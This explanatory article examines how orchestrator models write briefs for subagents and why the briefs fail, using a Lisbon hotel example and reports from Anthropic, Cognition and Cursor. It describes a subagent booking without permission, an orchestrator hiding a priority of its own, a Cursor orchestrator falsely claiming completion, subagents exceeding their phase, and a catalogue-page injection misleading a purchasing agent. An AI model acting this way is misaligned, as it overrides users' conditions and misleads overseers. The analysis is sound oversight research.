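# Task instructions from orchestrator models to subagents: how they fail and why

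## What an orchestrator does and what a brief contains

A language model works as an agent when it picks a tool such as a web search, reads the result, decides on the next step, and repeats this until it judges the task finished. Many products now use several agents for one job. One model, the orchestrator, splits the user's request into parts and assigns each part to a subagent, which is another model instance. The instructions it writes for a subagent are called a brief. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends this hierarchy as a starting point for teams new to such systems, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found it widely supported in coding agents by March 2026.

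The user normally writes only to the orchestrator, and the subagents work from what the orchestrator tells them. Builders and researchers report that these briefs are often vague, overlap, leave out conditions the user set, or contain details the user never gave.

### From request to answer

An orchestrator receives a request in its context, which is all the text available to a model instance while it works: its standing instructions, the conversation so far, and the files and tool results it has read. It then either does the job itself or splits it. Products differ in whether the orchestrator or the user decides to delegate. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, compares the task with a short description of each available subagent and delegates on its own. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes a version of its competing product, Codex, from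 when GPT-5.5 was the recommended model. That version delegates only when the user asks.

Next, the orchestrator writes a brief for each part. Users do not address a subagent directly, even when they pick it by name. In Claude Code, the user's full message goes to the main model, which writes the subagent's task from it. The user's transcript shows a single row with the subagent's name and a short description.

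The harness then starts a new model instance for each brief. The harness is the ordinary software around the models that passes messages, grants tools and sets limits. By default, Claude Code's harness runs at most 20 instances at once. It also lets subagents delegate, down to three layers below the main conversation, so a subagent may write briefs based on the one it received.

Each subagent does its part and sends back a final message. The orchestrator reads these messages, sends out more subagents if something is missing, and puts together the answer for the user. A handoff is any point where one agent's text becomes the basis for another agent's work, such as the brief or the subagent's reply.

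### Why designers separate the contexts

A model recalls the contents of its context less accurately as the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) grows, which is a drawback of the simpler approach of letting one model read everything. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this as true of all models, though some degrade more gradually. Part of the cause is the architecture, which relates every token to every other, so n tokens give n² pairs. An orchestrator's main conversation contains the user's requirements, and OpenAI warns that large volumes of test logs and exploration notes there can bury useful information.

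A subagent's intermediate work stays out of the orchestrator's context. According to Anthropic, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. At that rate, ten subagents that each read 50,000 tokens would read 500,000 in total and return 10,000 to 20,000 to the orchestrator.

Sometimes a job is too large for one context. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) had a team of agents translate a theorem of quantum physics into Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. They found that no single session could reliably hold the source papers, the existing code, the state of the proof and the intended theorem at once, so an orchestrator assigned bounded tasks to subagents.

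Separate contexts also allow parallel work, so independent parts of a task can finish in the time the slowest one takes. But Anthropic finds that multi-agent systems often take longer overall because they do much more computation in total, and it names thoroughness as their main benefit.

Delegation can also raise or lower cost. The same post puts the token use of multi-agent systems at 3 to 10 times that of a single agent on an equivalent task, so any saving comes from running the subagents on cheaper models. *Subagent Delegation*, Nous Research's manual for its Hermes agent, recommends using a frontier model to plan and inexpensive models to execute, since the subagents use most of the tokens. This assumes that a subtask with a clear goal, full context and a defined output usually doesn't need a frontier model's judgment, so the saving depends on a brief that provides all three.

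### What each side can see

A new subagent's context is nearly empty. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the subagent receives its own standing instructions, the brief, its tool definitions and usually a file of project rules. It does not receive the parent's conversation, tool results or standing instructions. Under the heading "Subagents Know Nothing", Nous Research gives "Fix the error" as an example of a bad brief. A subagent given only those words can't tell which error to fix. The corrected version names the file, the line, the error message and the function that causes the error.

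The file of project rules partly makes up for this, but not every subagent receives it. Claude Code's built-in subagents for exploring code and for planning start without it to stay fast and cheap, and Anthropic advises users to restate any rule those subagents need. A condition that the user typed into the conversation is not in that file, but it reaches the subagent if the orchestrator writes it into the brief.

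The orchestrator may also no longer have the condition in its context when it writes the brief. When a conversation grows too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in their paper on the open-source agent framework *SemaClaw*, point out that this summary can drop a constraint the user stated early on, with no sign that anything is missing. The agent then reasons from the incomplete summary, and it cannot recover the constraint once the original history is gone.

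The orchestrator normally sees a subagent's final reply but none of the work behind it. According to *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, source links, qualifiers and open questions are the first things lost when one agent summarizes for another. A subagent that had to guess what its brief meant may therefore return a confident answer that doesn't mention the guess.

Some designs relax the separation. A *fork* in Claude Code is a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation, and Anthropic suggests it for tasks where any other subagent would need too much background. A fork protects against a condition missing from the brief, but it puts a long history in the subagent's context. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the parent works from the subagents' full transcripts, including tool calls, and can resume an earlier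 subagent in its existing context.

### A subagent as four choices

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, a benchmark for models in the role of orchestrator, give a compact formal description. At each step the orchestrator observes the state of the whole system and chooses an action. If the action is to create a subagent, it has to specify

φ = (r, m, τ, c)

where r is a description of the subagent's role, m is the model that runs it, τ is the set of tools it may use (a subset of all the tools in the system), and c is its local context or subtask prompt. *AOrchestra* (2026) has a parallel scheme of instruction, context, tools and model. It divides c in two, with the objective and success criteria on one side and the background material on the other, which is a useful distinction: an orchestrator can state a goal perfectly and still leave out the facts needed to reach it.

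In Gao and colleagues' notation, the user's request, x, is an input to the whole system and is not one of the four components of φ. The orchestrator must therefore put whatever the subagent needs from x into words, in r or c, or build it into the choice of tools. Limiting the tools is the stronger constraint. A rule in c works only if the subagent follows it, whereas a subagent without a payment tool in τ cannot use that tool to pay, however badly the orchestrator wrote the rest.

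### The parts of a complete brief

Builders largely agree on what belongs in c. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) asks for an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. UT Austin teaches the same four fields as a contract and puts a budget and a stop rule under the boundaries. With the stop rule and the user's own conditions as separate items, a complete brief has six parts:

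- the objective, meaning what the subagent should find or produce and how to tell that it has succeeded;
- the boundaries, meaning which piece of the job is this subagent's and which pieces it should leave alone;
- the tools and sources it should use;
- the output format, which some harnesses can check (Hermes compares a reply with a prescribed structure and gives the subagent one chance to correct it);
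- the constraints, meaning conditions the user or a policy has set on how the subagent may do the task;
- the stopping condition, such as a number of sources, a time limit, or a finding after which further search is pointless.

A brief should list constraints separately from boundaries because the constraints come from the user. The orchestrator sets the boundaries when it divides the work and may change them later, but it may not change the user's constraints.

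### One request, four briefs

An invented case shows how the parts work. A user writes to a travel assistant:

> Find me three hotels in Lisbon for the nights of 14, 15 and 16 May, under 120 euros a night, wheelchair-accessible. Don't book anything without asking me.

The orchestrator decides to use two subagents, one for the historic centre and one for the rest of the city. Both have a search tool and a booking tool. Here is a vague brief for the first:

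> Find some good accessible hotels in Lisbon.

The dates, the price limit and the rule about booking are all missing, and so is the division of the city, which means that both subagents may search the same streets. "Accessible" on its own could also mean close to a metro station. A complete brief is longer:

> Find up to three hotels in the historic centre of Lisbon (Baixa, Chiado, Alfama) with a room free on the nights of 14, 15 and 16 May. Another subagent covers the rest of the city. The user set three conditions: the hotel must cost under 120 euros a night, it must be wheelchair-accessible, and nothing may be booked without asking the user. Use the search tool and check access on each hotel's own page. For each hotel, return the name, the nightly price, a link, and the sentence that supports the claim about wheelchair access. The user did not say how many people are travelling, so quote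 the price of a double room and say that you did. Stop when you have three hotels that qualify or have checked twenty. If fewer than three qualify, report only those.

Even this brief contains a detail the user never wrote, the double room. The orchestrator had to guess, but it labeled the guess and asked the subagent to repeat it in the reply, so the user can correct it.

Now take the complete brief and delete one condition:

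> The user's conditions are: under 120 euros a night; wheelchair-accessible.

The subagent finds a hotel with one room left at 112 euros and free cancellation, and reserves it. It did well by the brief it was given. A harness might have prevented the reservation. Zhu and colleagues build permission checkpoints into theirs, so that a high-risk action waits for the user's explicit approval, and in Claude Code no message from any agent counts as the user's approval. But permission checks only cover actions. If the orchestrator had instead left "wheelchair-accessible" out of the brief, the subagent would have done nothing that a check could catch, and the user might not have learned of the mistake until arriving at the hotel.

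The fourth brief keeps every condition and adds a sentence:

> The user has limited mobility and will want a quiet four-star hotel close to the main sights.

The user wrote none of this, and the wheelchair may belong to a companion. The subagent skips every three-star hotel and returns three hotels that meet all the stated conditions. This failure is harder to notice than the unwanted reservation, because the answer looks right and the user never sees the hotels the subagent skipped.

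A similar case occurred in practice in the physics project. Early on, the agents adopted an extra normalization condition that made the theorem easier to prove but that most of the relevant objects cannot satisfy. Lean accepted the result because the proof was valid for the narrower statement, and the agents built many later steps on it. Human reviewers had to point out that the theorem was no longer the intended one. Lu and colleagues report that corrections of this kind took the most work. They attribute the condition to the agents as a group, so the case is good evidence of how much work an added assumption can create, but only weak evidence that orchestrators write such assumptions into briefs.

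### The question of causes

A reader cannot tell from a brief alone why it departs from the request, because different causes can produce the same text. The rule about booking, for example, may be missing because of a skill failure, where the orchestrator is unable to write a better brief, perhaps because it does not anticipate what a subagent with a booking tool will do. The cause could also be a context-boundary loss, where a summary dropped the rule or the orchestrator overlooked that the subagent could not see the conversation. Or it could be an imposed priority, where the orchestrator left the rule out because it was pursuing an aim of its own that the user never gave it, such as a finished booking.

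Anyone who trusts an orchestrator to instruct subagents also trusts it to convey what the user wants, in text the user seldom reads. Better training and harnesses can fix missing skill and lost information, but if an orchestrator had priorities of its own, writing better briefs would make it more effective at passing those priorities to its subagents.

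## Possible explanations of a bad brief and what each predicts

A fourth explanation, added assumption, covers a common case that skill failure, context-boundary loss and imposed priority do not. An orchestrator may write well, have the whole conversation in its context and pursue no aim of its own, and still fill a gap in the request with something it believes but the user never said. There is a serious argument for each of the four explanations.

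### The argument for each explanation

Skill failure requires the fewest assumptions. A model can be very good at a job, such as finding hotels, and bad at writing briefs for it. To write a good brief, the orchestrator has to anticipate how a reader with none of the background could misread it, and divide the work so that the parts neither overlap nor leave gaps. If a model lacks this skill, we should expect vague and overlapping briefs without any other cause.

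Context-boundary loss can lead even a skilled orchestrator to write a bad brief, because the orchestrator has to decide what the subagent will need before the subagent starts. Suppose the Lisbon subagent finds a hotel with a ramp at the entrance and a bathroom door 70 centimetres wide. Whether the door is wide enough depends on the wheelchair, which the user may have described forty messages earlier, when nothing suggested that its width would matter. If this explanation is right, a better orchestrator would pass on more of the relevant details but never all of them, because the separation of contexts causes the failure.

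Orchestrators add assumptions to briefs through the same ability that makes delegation useful, which is filling gaps in the user's request. A user who had to specify everything might as well do the job alone. But when the orchestrator doesn't label its guesses, a subagent that cannot see the conversation has no way to tell them from what the user said.

An imposed priority could come from training. If developers reward a model for finishing tasks, it may become disposed to finish them even when a user's condition stands in the way. This explanation requires only that the changes in the model's briefs consistently serve one aim that the user did not set. The model need not want anything in the human sense or plan against the user.

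### Why a single brief does not settle the cause

Take the sentence that the orchestrator added in the Lisbon case, about a user with limited mobility who will want a quiet four-star hotel near the sights. All four explanations fit it:

- The orchestrator may have padded the brief with typical travel-agency detail because it cannot tell useful background from filler (skill failure).
- A summary of the conversation may have merged this trip with an earlier one, for which the user did want four stars (context-boundary loss).
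- The orchestrator may believe that wheelchair users generally prefer quiet, central hotels (added assumption).
- Training may have left it with a lean towards expensive hotels, which the sentence serves by excluding the three-star ones (imposed priority).

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, give part of this difficulty a mathematical form. They model people (principals) who hand decisions to machines (agents), and they give each person and each machine a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. One of their examples has two self-driving cars choosing between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car may take the motorway against its passenger's wishes because its objective differs from the passenger's, which is a problem of alignment. It may also take the wrong road because it cannot calculate the best one, which is a problem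 of capability. They define the two separately:

alignment = 1 − ½ · m(û − u)

capability = 1 − ε

Here û is the principal's utility function and u is the agent's, both rescaled so that only their preferences count, and m measures the distance between them. Alignment ranges from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. The quantity ε is the share of achievable utility that the agent fails to obtain. If the briefs an orchestrator could write range in value from 0 to 10 for its own aims, and it writes one with a value of 7, then ε is 0.3 and its capability is 0.7.

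Capability is measured against the agent's own aims, so capability and alignment can take any combination of values. An orchestrator with a capability of 1 and low alignment writes briefs that perfectly suit the wrong purpose. One bad brief isn't enough to determine both values, because a mediocre attempt at the user's aim and an excellent attempt at a different aim can produce the same text.

Sourbut and colleagues also point out that good control of every agent, even combined with identical preferences, does not guarantee a good result. Several outcomes may be equally good, and the agents may fail to settle on the same one. For example, two Lisbon subagents with enough skill and the right aim might both start with the hotels in Alfama because neither can see what the other is doing.

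### Predictions

A set of briefs written under conditions that an experimenter varies can separate causes that look the same in a single brief.

If bad briefs come from the orchestrator's lack of skill, a stronger model, a better prompt or training in delegation should make the errors less common. The errors should also follow no consistent pattern. One brief might omit the price, another might get the dates wrong, and a third might ask for far too much.

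Boundary losses should disappear when the subagent receives the full context, meaning the user's original messages. If a harness has already replaced those messages with a summary, a copy of the orchestrator's current context would have the same gap.

An added assumption is a belief about the user or the world, so its accuracy should depend on what the model knows. The model will probably guess right about hotels in Lisbon but may well be wrong about the bylaws of a small housing cooperative. It should also drop an assumption when given evidence against it, such as a user writing that three-star hotels are fine.

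An imposed priority does not depend on the orchestrator's estimate of what the user wants, so it should persist even when the user states clearly what they want. It should also bias briefs in the same direction across very different tasks, such as booking hotels and writing software.

| Explanation | With a stronger model or better prompt | When the subagent also gets the user's original messages | Across many tasks | After a clear contrary instruction |
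|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill failure | Errors become rarer | The brief is as bad as before, though the subagent may work around it | Errors point in no constant direction | Errors of that kind usually stop |
| Context-boundary loss | Some improvement, with a remainder | The failure vanishes | Failures cluster where the work depends on details outside the brief | The failure stops only if the instruction reaches the subagent |
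| Added assumption | Guesses improve where the model's knowledge does | The subagent can spot guesses that contradict the user | Guesses are right on familiar subjects and wrong on unfamiliar ones | The orchestrator drops the guess |
| Imposed priority | No reliable improvement, and possibly better concealment | The brief still leans, though the subagent may notice | The lean keeps the same direction | The lean persists |

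Passing on the full context can mislead as a test, because it also lets the subagent repair failures unrelated to the boundary. A subagent that reads "Don't book anything without asking me" in the user's own message can obey it whether the orchestrator left the rule out through clumsiness or in order to get a booking. A better final answer is therefore weak evidence for a boundary loss, and the brief itself needs checking too. If the rule was in the orchestrator's context and plainly mattered, the separation of contexts cannot by itself explain why the brief lacks it.

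Errors that consistently point in one direction are also ambiguous. Leaving out a condition usually makes a task easier to finish, so an orchestrator that omits conditions at random will seem to favor finishing. A fairer test compares two equally long and prominent conditions, only one of which obstructs the suspected aim. If the orchestrator is optimizing for completed bookings, it should omit "ask me before booking" more often than "book the first hotel that qualifies". If it is omitting conditions at random, it should omit both about equally often.

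Assumptions can also cause errors that lean in one direction. A model that assumes every user is an American tourist will make similar mistakes in every city. A contrary instruction should correct an assumption but not override an imposed priority, so it can distinguish the two if the orchestrator follows other equally plain instructions. If it ignores those too, inattention is the more likely cause.

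The experimenter also has to check the orchestrator's standing instructions. A travel company might tell its orchestrator to prefer partner hotels. The briefs would then favor those hotels every time, perhaps even after the user objected, but the priority would be the company's.

Causes can also combine. A summary may drop the number of travelers, and the orchestrator may then fill in a number of its own. The error would look like an added assumption, but restoring the original conversation would fix it.

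### The principal-agent account

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's 1976 economic theory of managers and shareholders. In this theory, a principal engages an agent to act on its behalf and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. When their interests or information differ, the arrangement has costs. The principal pays for monitoring, the agent pays for bonding (commitments that restrict what it can do), and a residual loss remains because the agent still makes some decisions differently than the principal would.

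Darapaneni and colleagues hold that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, so the classical source of trouble, such as a manager who prefers leisure, drops out. They attribute the remaining loss to three gaps:

- Specification gap: nobody can write an objective completely, and the agent pursues the written version. An agent with the instruction to resolve tickets quickly closes them unresolved.
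- Information gap: the agent reads sources the principal never sees. In their illustration, text on a vendor's catalogue page leads a purchasing agent to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, and it places forty orders at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review.
- Hidden action: the principal sees the outcome but not the actions and reasoning behind it.

These gaps overlap with much of skill failure, boundary loss and added assumption. Imposed priority is missing because the premise excludes it, and Darapaneni and colleagues do not test that premise. Sourbut and colleagues instead let the agent's preferences differ from the principal's. This disagreement affects what one should do about bad briefs. If interests do not diverge, incentives cannot help, and the remedies are human review and built-in limits. In a chain of agents, however, the reviewer is often another agent.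 Darapaneni and colleagues want at least one point in the chain to check against an independent source. That check would matter more if models did have priorities, because a reviewer built on the same model might share them.

### How much intent a chain might lose

Each handoff in a chain is a new principal-agent relationship with its own gaps. Darapaneni and colleagues suppose that each one preserves the principal's intent with probability 1 − ε. After two handoffs (1 − ε)² is left, after three (1 − ε)³, and so on, which makes the share lost after k handoffs

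1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε = 0.03, the loss is 8.7 percent after three handoffs, 14.1 percent after five, and 26.3 percent after ten. Claude Code allows a depth of three handoffs below its main conversation by default.

These numbers come from a conceptual model, and the 3 percent was chosen rather than measured. Darapaneni and colleagues list how such losses compound along real chains as an open question. The choice of ε changes the result considerably, from a 4.9 percent loss after five handoffs if ε is 0.01 to 26.6 percent if ε is 0.06.

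The formula also makes three doubtful assumptions: that every handoff loses the same share, that the losses are independent, and that nothing lost is recovered. A handoff that condenses a long conversation probably loses more than one that forwards a short list. If the same model writes every brief, it will probably keep treating the same conditions as important, so the total loss would grow more slowly than the formula implies. A subagent that reads the original request, or asks the user, can recover what an earlier brief left out. The formula also omits additions, such as the four-star sentence in the Lisbon brief, which removed none of the user's conditions and so would not show up in a count of lost ones.

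The same arithmetic applies to parallel subagents. If an orchestrator writes five briefs and each has an independent 3 percent chance of omitting the rule about booking, the chance that at least one omits it is again 14.1 percent. This may be the more relevant figure for a prohibition, since a single subagent without the rule can make the unwanted reservation.

### When a departure is illegitimate

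A brief that only repeated the request would not help divide the work, so a brief can differ from the request without being faulty. Whether a particular difference is a fault depends on what the orchestrator is allowed to decide.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority. It orders the parties in five layers: the user, the operator (the organization that configures and runs the system), the orchestrator, the subagents, and the tools. Legitimate authority comes from the user, within the operator's policies, and each step should pass on no more than it received. The orchestrator is "not an inherently trusted decision-maker", so the system has to check its proposed actions against what the user delegated. Users should also be able to trace an action back to what they delegated and contest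 it.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish the path of authority from the path of information, which is where each piece of content came from and where it may go. In the Lisbon briefs, deleting the rule about booking removes information and also widens the subagent's apparent authority. The subagent now works as if it may reserve a room, which the user had not allowed even the orchestrator to do. The four-star sentence narrows the task. It grants no new power, so a check on authority would miss it, even though it rules out several suitable hotels.

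A standard for briefs therefore needs more than a limit on authority. The orchestrator may fill a gap the user left open, but it may not replace something the user decided, and the user must be able to find and change the added detail. The labeled double room in the complete Lisbon brief meets this standard, but the four-star sentence does not, because the user never learns of it.

An orchestrator that hides a guess takes a decision away from the user, even if the guess is right. If it labels the guess and turns out to be wrong, it has made an ordinary mistake. Any of the four causes can produce an illegitimate departure, so such a departure doesn't show that the orchestrator had a priority of its own.

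### What developers' published rules say

*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, addresses the relationship between an orchestrator and its subagents. Anthropic, operators and users are Claude's "principals", the parties whose instructions it should give weight to. When Claude directs subagents that are also Claude, it acts as an operator or a user, or both, for each of them. Their replies count as information, so instructions in a reply do not bind the orchestrator. This passage does not specify what a brief should contain, and Anthropic expects to provide more detailed guidance on such settings.

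These roles give the brief considerable weight. Anthropic compares an operator to a relatively trusted employer and asks Claude to follow restrictive or unusual instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. Claude should give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm rises. A subagent that follows this rule has no reason to question a brief that omits a price limit, so the orchestrator has to get the brief right.

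Several of the constitution's general rules apply to that burden. Claude should read a request neither too literally nor too liberally, avoid making too many assumptions about what the user "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, though not more often than a simple task requires. If it declines part of a task, it should say so rather than quietly deliver something worse. Applied to delegation, this last rule would let an orchestrator openly refuse to pass on a harmful request, but not write a deliberately weak brief for it.

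The constitution also ranks safety and ethics above helpfulness to the user. An orchestrator that leans towards caution in every task may therefore be following a priority that the user did not set but its developer intended and published.

OpenAI revised its counterpart, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover something, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example from the new text, in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets the person correct it. The example concerns a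 reply to a user, but by the same test the labeled double room would be acceptable in a brief and the hidden preference for four stars would not.

In its developer documentation, OpenAI recommends giving each subagent a clear question and an expected result, and keeping short tasks and dependent steps in the main agent. This advice is aimed at skill failures and boundary losses.

Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents describe. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He objected that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. In briefs, one difficult case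 is an assumption that the orchestrator mistakes for a fact. A rule to make assumptions visible does not help there, because an orchestrator cannot label a guess that it does not recognize as one.

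## What builders of deployed systems report

In June 2025, Anthropic published the most detailed account of bad briefs in a working product. It covers Research, a feature that lets Claude search the web and a user's connected files to answer complex questions.

### Anthropic's Research feature

In Research, the orchestrator studies the question, makes a plan and saves it to a memory outside its context, because the harness cuts off contexts longer than 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five subagents in parallel and waits for all of them to finish. Each subagent searches, judges what it found and refines its next query. The orchestrator reads the results and either starts another round or writes the report, and a separate agent matches the report's claims to sources. The orchestrator cannot steer the subagents during a round, and they cannot coordinate with each other, so a mistake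 in a brief lasts at least until the round ends.

Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system started 50 subagents for simple queries and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and the subagents distracted each other with updates. Anthropic at first let the orchestrator write short briefs such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

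Anthropic does not give the user's question, so the wrong year is hard to explain. If the user asked about the current shortage, the orchestrator left out the date, but if the question was as short as the brief, the orchestrator passed on an ambiguity. The duplicated searches are easier to explain because the orchestrator had decided how to divide the question and so had all the information it needed to give each subagent a different part.

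Anthropic's developers responded by changing the orchestrator's standing instructions to ask for complete briefs and to include rules about effort. Finding a simple fact needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison might need two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten subagents with clearly separate responsibilities. The developers also had the orchestrator reason in writing before delegating, to judge the query's complexity and define each subagent's role. As Willison noted, Anthropic published example prompts from the system, so other builders can copy them.

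### What Anthropic measured

A Claude Opus 4 orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly and sequentially and failed.

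This comparison does not show how much delegation itself contributed, because Anthropic does not report how a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens. Its agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95 percent. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens for the task.

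None of these figures measures the quality of briefs. Anthropic does not report how often briefs were vague or subagents duplicated work, before or after it changed the instructions. It says a prompt change might raise a success rate from 30 to 80 percent, but only to illustrate why small tests are enough early on. Its own early tests used about 20 queries. The improvements it quantifies are in speed. After an agent rewrote a faulty tool description, later agents finished their tasks in 40 percent less time, and running subagents and tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90 percent for complex queries.

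The new instructions probably helped, since the developers watched agents work step by step and could see what changed. But Anthropic found that small changes to the orchestrator can unpredictably alter how its subagents behave, so it would be difficult to attribute the improvement to any one rule, even with the logs.

### Cognition's objection

The day before Anthropic's report, Yan (2025), a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* that better briefs would not be enough. Yan imagines an orchestrator that has to build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. It assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and makes scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

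Yan thinks giving both subagents the user's original request is not enough, because in a real product the request usually develops over several messages, and the orchestrator may have read files before deciding how to split the job. Any of those details could change what a subtask means. He therefore recommends sharing the full history of each agent's work. But two subagents working at the same time still cannot see each other's choices, so the bird and background may end up in different visual styles. Yan's principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

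If Yan is right, writing better briefs can only help so much. To prevent every conflict, the orchestrator would have to make all the small decisions in advance, which would mean doing much of the job itself.

Flappy Bird is a thought experiment, but Yan also describes a failure from real products. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe a change in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous. By 2025, builders more often had one model both decide on the edit and make it, which removed the handoff.

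Yan's default was a single agent that does everything in sequence. For jobs too long for one context window, he suggested using a separate model to compress the history, which he said was hard to get right. Compression also brings back the risk that a summary drops one of the user's conditions.

The disagreement with Anthropic was limited, because Anthropic also considered most coding tasks a poor fit for multi-agent systems. Its reasons were that coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel and that models were not yet good at delegating in real time. Overlap between subagents does less harm in research, where reading the same page twice wastes money, than in coding, where two subagents editing the same program can break it.

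### What Cognition changed its mind about

Cognition held this position for some time. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, September 2025), based on a session with Yan, compared splitting a task between agents to a game of telephone. By April 2026 the company had partly revised its view. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still finds little real use for large groups of agents that write code in parallel, but he reports success with designs in which several agents contribute ideas and only one makes changes.

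One of these designs is an exception to Yan's earlier rule about sharing context. Cognition has a second agent review Devin's code, and it catches an average of two bugs per submission, about 58 percent of them severe. The review works best when the two agents share no context beforehand. Yan says the reviewer has to reason from the code alone, so it can question things the coder accepted, including an insecure pattern the user asked for. He says its shorter context also helps it notice more. Devin then uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which findings to act on.

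Another design lets a cheap model consult an expensive one. Cognition tried this with its own model, SWE-1.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but SWE-1.5 was too weak to judge when to request help or what to request. Cognition found it better to send the expensive model a copy of the cheap model's whole context with a broad question such as "what should I do?", which made the handoff depend less on the cheap model's ability to describe its problem.

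Cognition now also offers a manager Devin that divides large jobs among child Devins. Yan reports that managers tend to write overly prescriptive briefs, which backfires when they lack deep context about the codebase. Managers also mistakenly treat their own state as shared with the children. By default, a child does not pass on discoveries that its siblings need.

Yan attributes much of this to training. He says the managers learned on small delegated tasks, and the models never trained in environments where agents had to pass messages through a manager. If he is right, the false belief about shared state is a skill failure that leads to a context-boundary loss, since a manager that understood what its children could see might have written down the missing facts. Excessive prescription is closer to an added assumption, because the manager specifies details of code it has not read. Yan says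 each problem took dedicated work to fix, but he gives no figures for how common the problems were before or after the fixes.

### When the orchestrator writes too much

Company reports seldom print a whole brief, but a bug report on the user forum for the code editor Cursor contains most of one. In *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents*, Kolev (2026) describes a subagent that already had instructions for writing his team's pull requests (proposals to merge code changes). His message to it was "that looks great, now let's open PRs for all of these changes". The orchestrator turned this into a long brief with file lists, code differences, old task lists, a procedure and its own template for the pull request descriptions. Kolev, who had selected Cursor's Composer 2.5 model, complains that some of the added context was stale or incorrect and that it caused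 the subagent to fail or ignore its original instructions.

Parts of the brief are easy to defend. The subagent could not see the conversation, so "these changes" would have told it little, and the brief marks its guess at the branch name as "likely". But it states as fact that the user had authorized commits and pushes, which Kolev's message did not mention. This was a reasonable inference, since opening a pull request normally requires both, but the subagent could not have known it was an inference.

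A Cursor employee attributed the length of the brief to the harness, whose standing instructions to the orchestrator call for "a highly detailed task description with all necessary context". The employee also wondered whether the model was the cause, since early reports suggested that Composer 2.5 could ignore direct requests. The instruction is similar to Anthropic's remedy for short briefs, but here it seems to have made the brief too long. An orchestrator that follows it still needs to know what context the subagent already has.

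Not every bad result comes from the brief. In *Web triggered agents spawning incorrect subagents*, another thread on the forum, a user's subagents went beyond their assigned phase. For example, an agent meant only for cleanup would start implementing the whole plan. Cursor replied that the harness had started the right subagent with the user's own instructions attached, but Composer 2.5 had not followed them. It added that the problem was more common in cloud sessions, where subagents had none of the parent's history.

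Some builders avoid orchestrator-written instructions when the task is always the same. LangChain's *How we built LangSmith Engine* describes an agent that searches the logs of other agents for recurring faults. Its developers wrote a fixed prompt for the subagents that screen logs in groups of about 20. The orchestrator writes prompts only for the deeper investigations, which vary too much for a fixed prompt. LangChain does not report how good the orchestrator's prompts are.

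### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor's engineers tested delegation on a much larger scale in early 2026, when they had hundreds of agents build a web browser. They began without an orchestrator. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how agents of equal rank claimed tasks in a shared file, using locks to prevent two agents from taking the same one. Agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the speed of two or three. After the engineers replaced the locks, the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, which was the deeper problem.

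The engineers therefore put an orchestrator in charge. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that one version had to plan, explore, assign tasks, check on workers, review and edit code, merge the results and decide when the job was done. It paused at random, refused to create more than a few narrow tasks, and claimed to have finished when it had not.

Lin concluded that the orchestrator claimed completion too early because it had too many roles. In the final design, planners write no code, subplanners take full charge of part of the project, and each worker does a single task. Lin reports that the harness has needed no major changes since, which fits overload better than a fixed aim of finishing. LangChain's developers came to a similar conclusion on a smaller scale. Their main agent struggled to propose reliable fixes while it was also finding and recording faults, so they gave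 the fixes to a separate agent.

Lin traces many of the remaining problems to the instructions that people gave the system. When told to implement web standards without any priorities, agents spent their time on obscure features. An instruction to "generate many tasks" produced only a few, while a request for 20 to 100 led to much more ambitious planning. Lin also found that models given a list of specific things to do neglected whatever was not on it. In these cases an orchestrator could pass on the request faithfully and still write a poor brief, because the request was vague.

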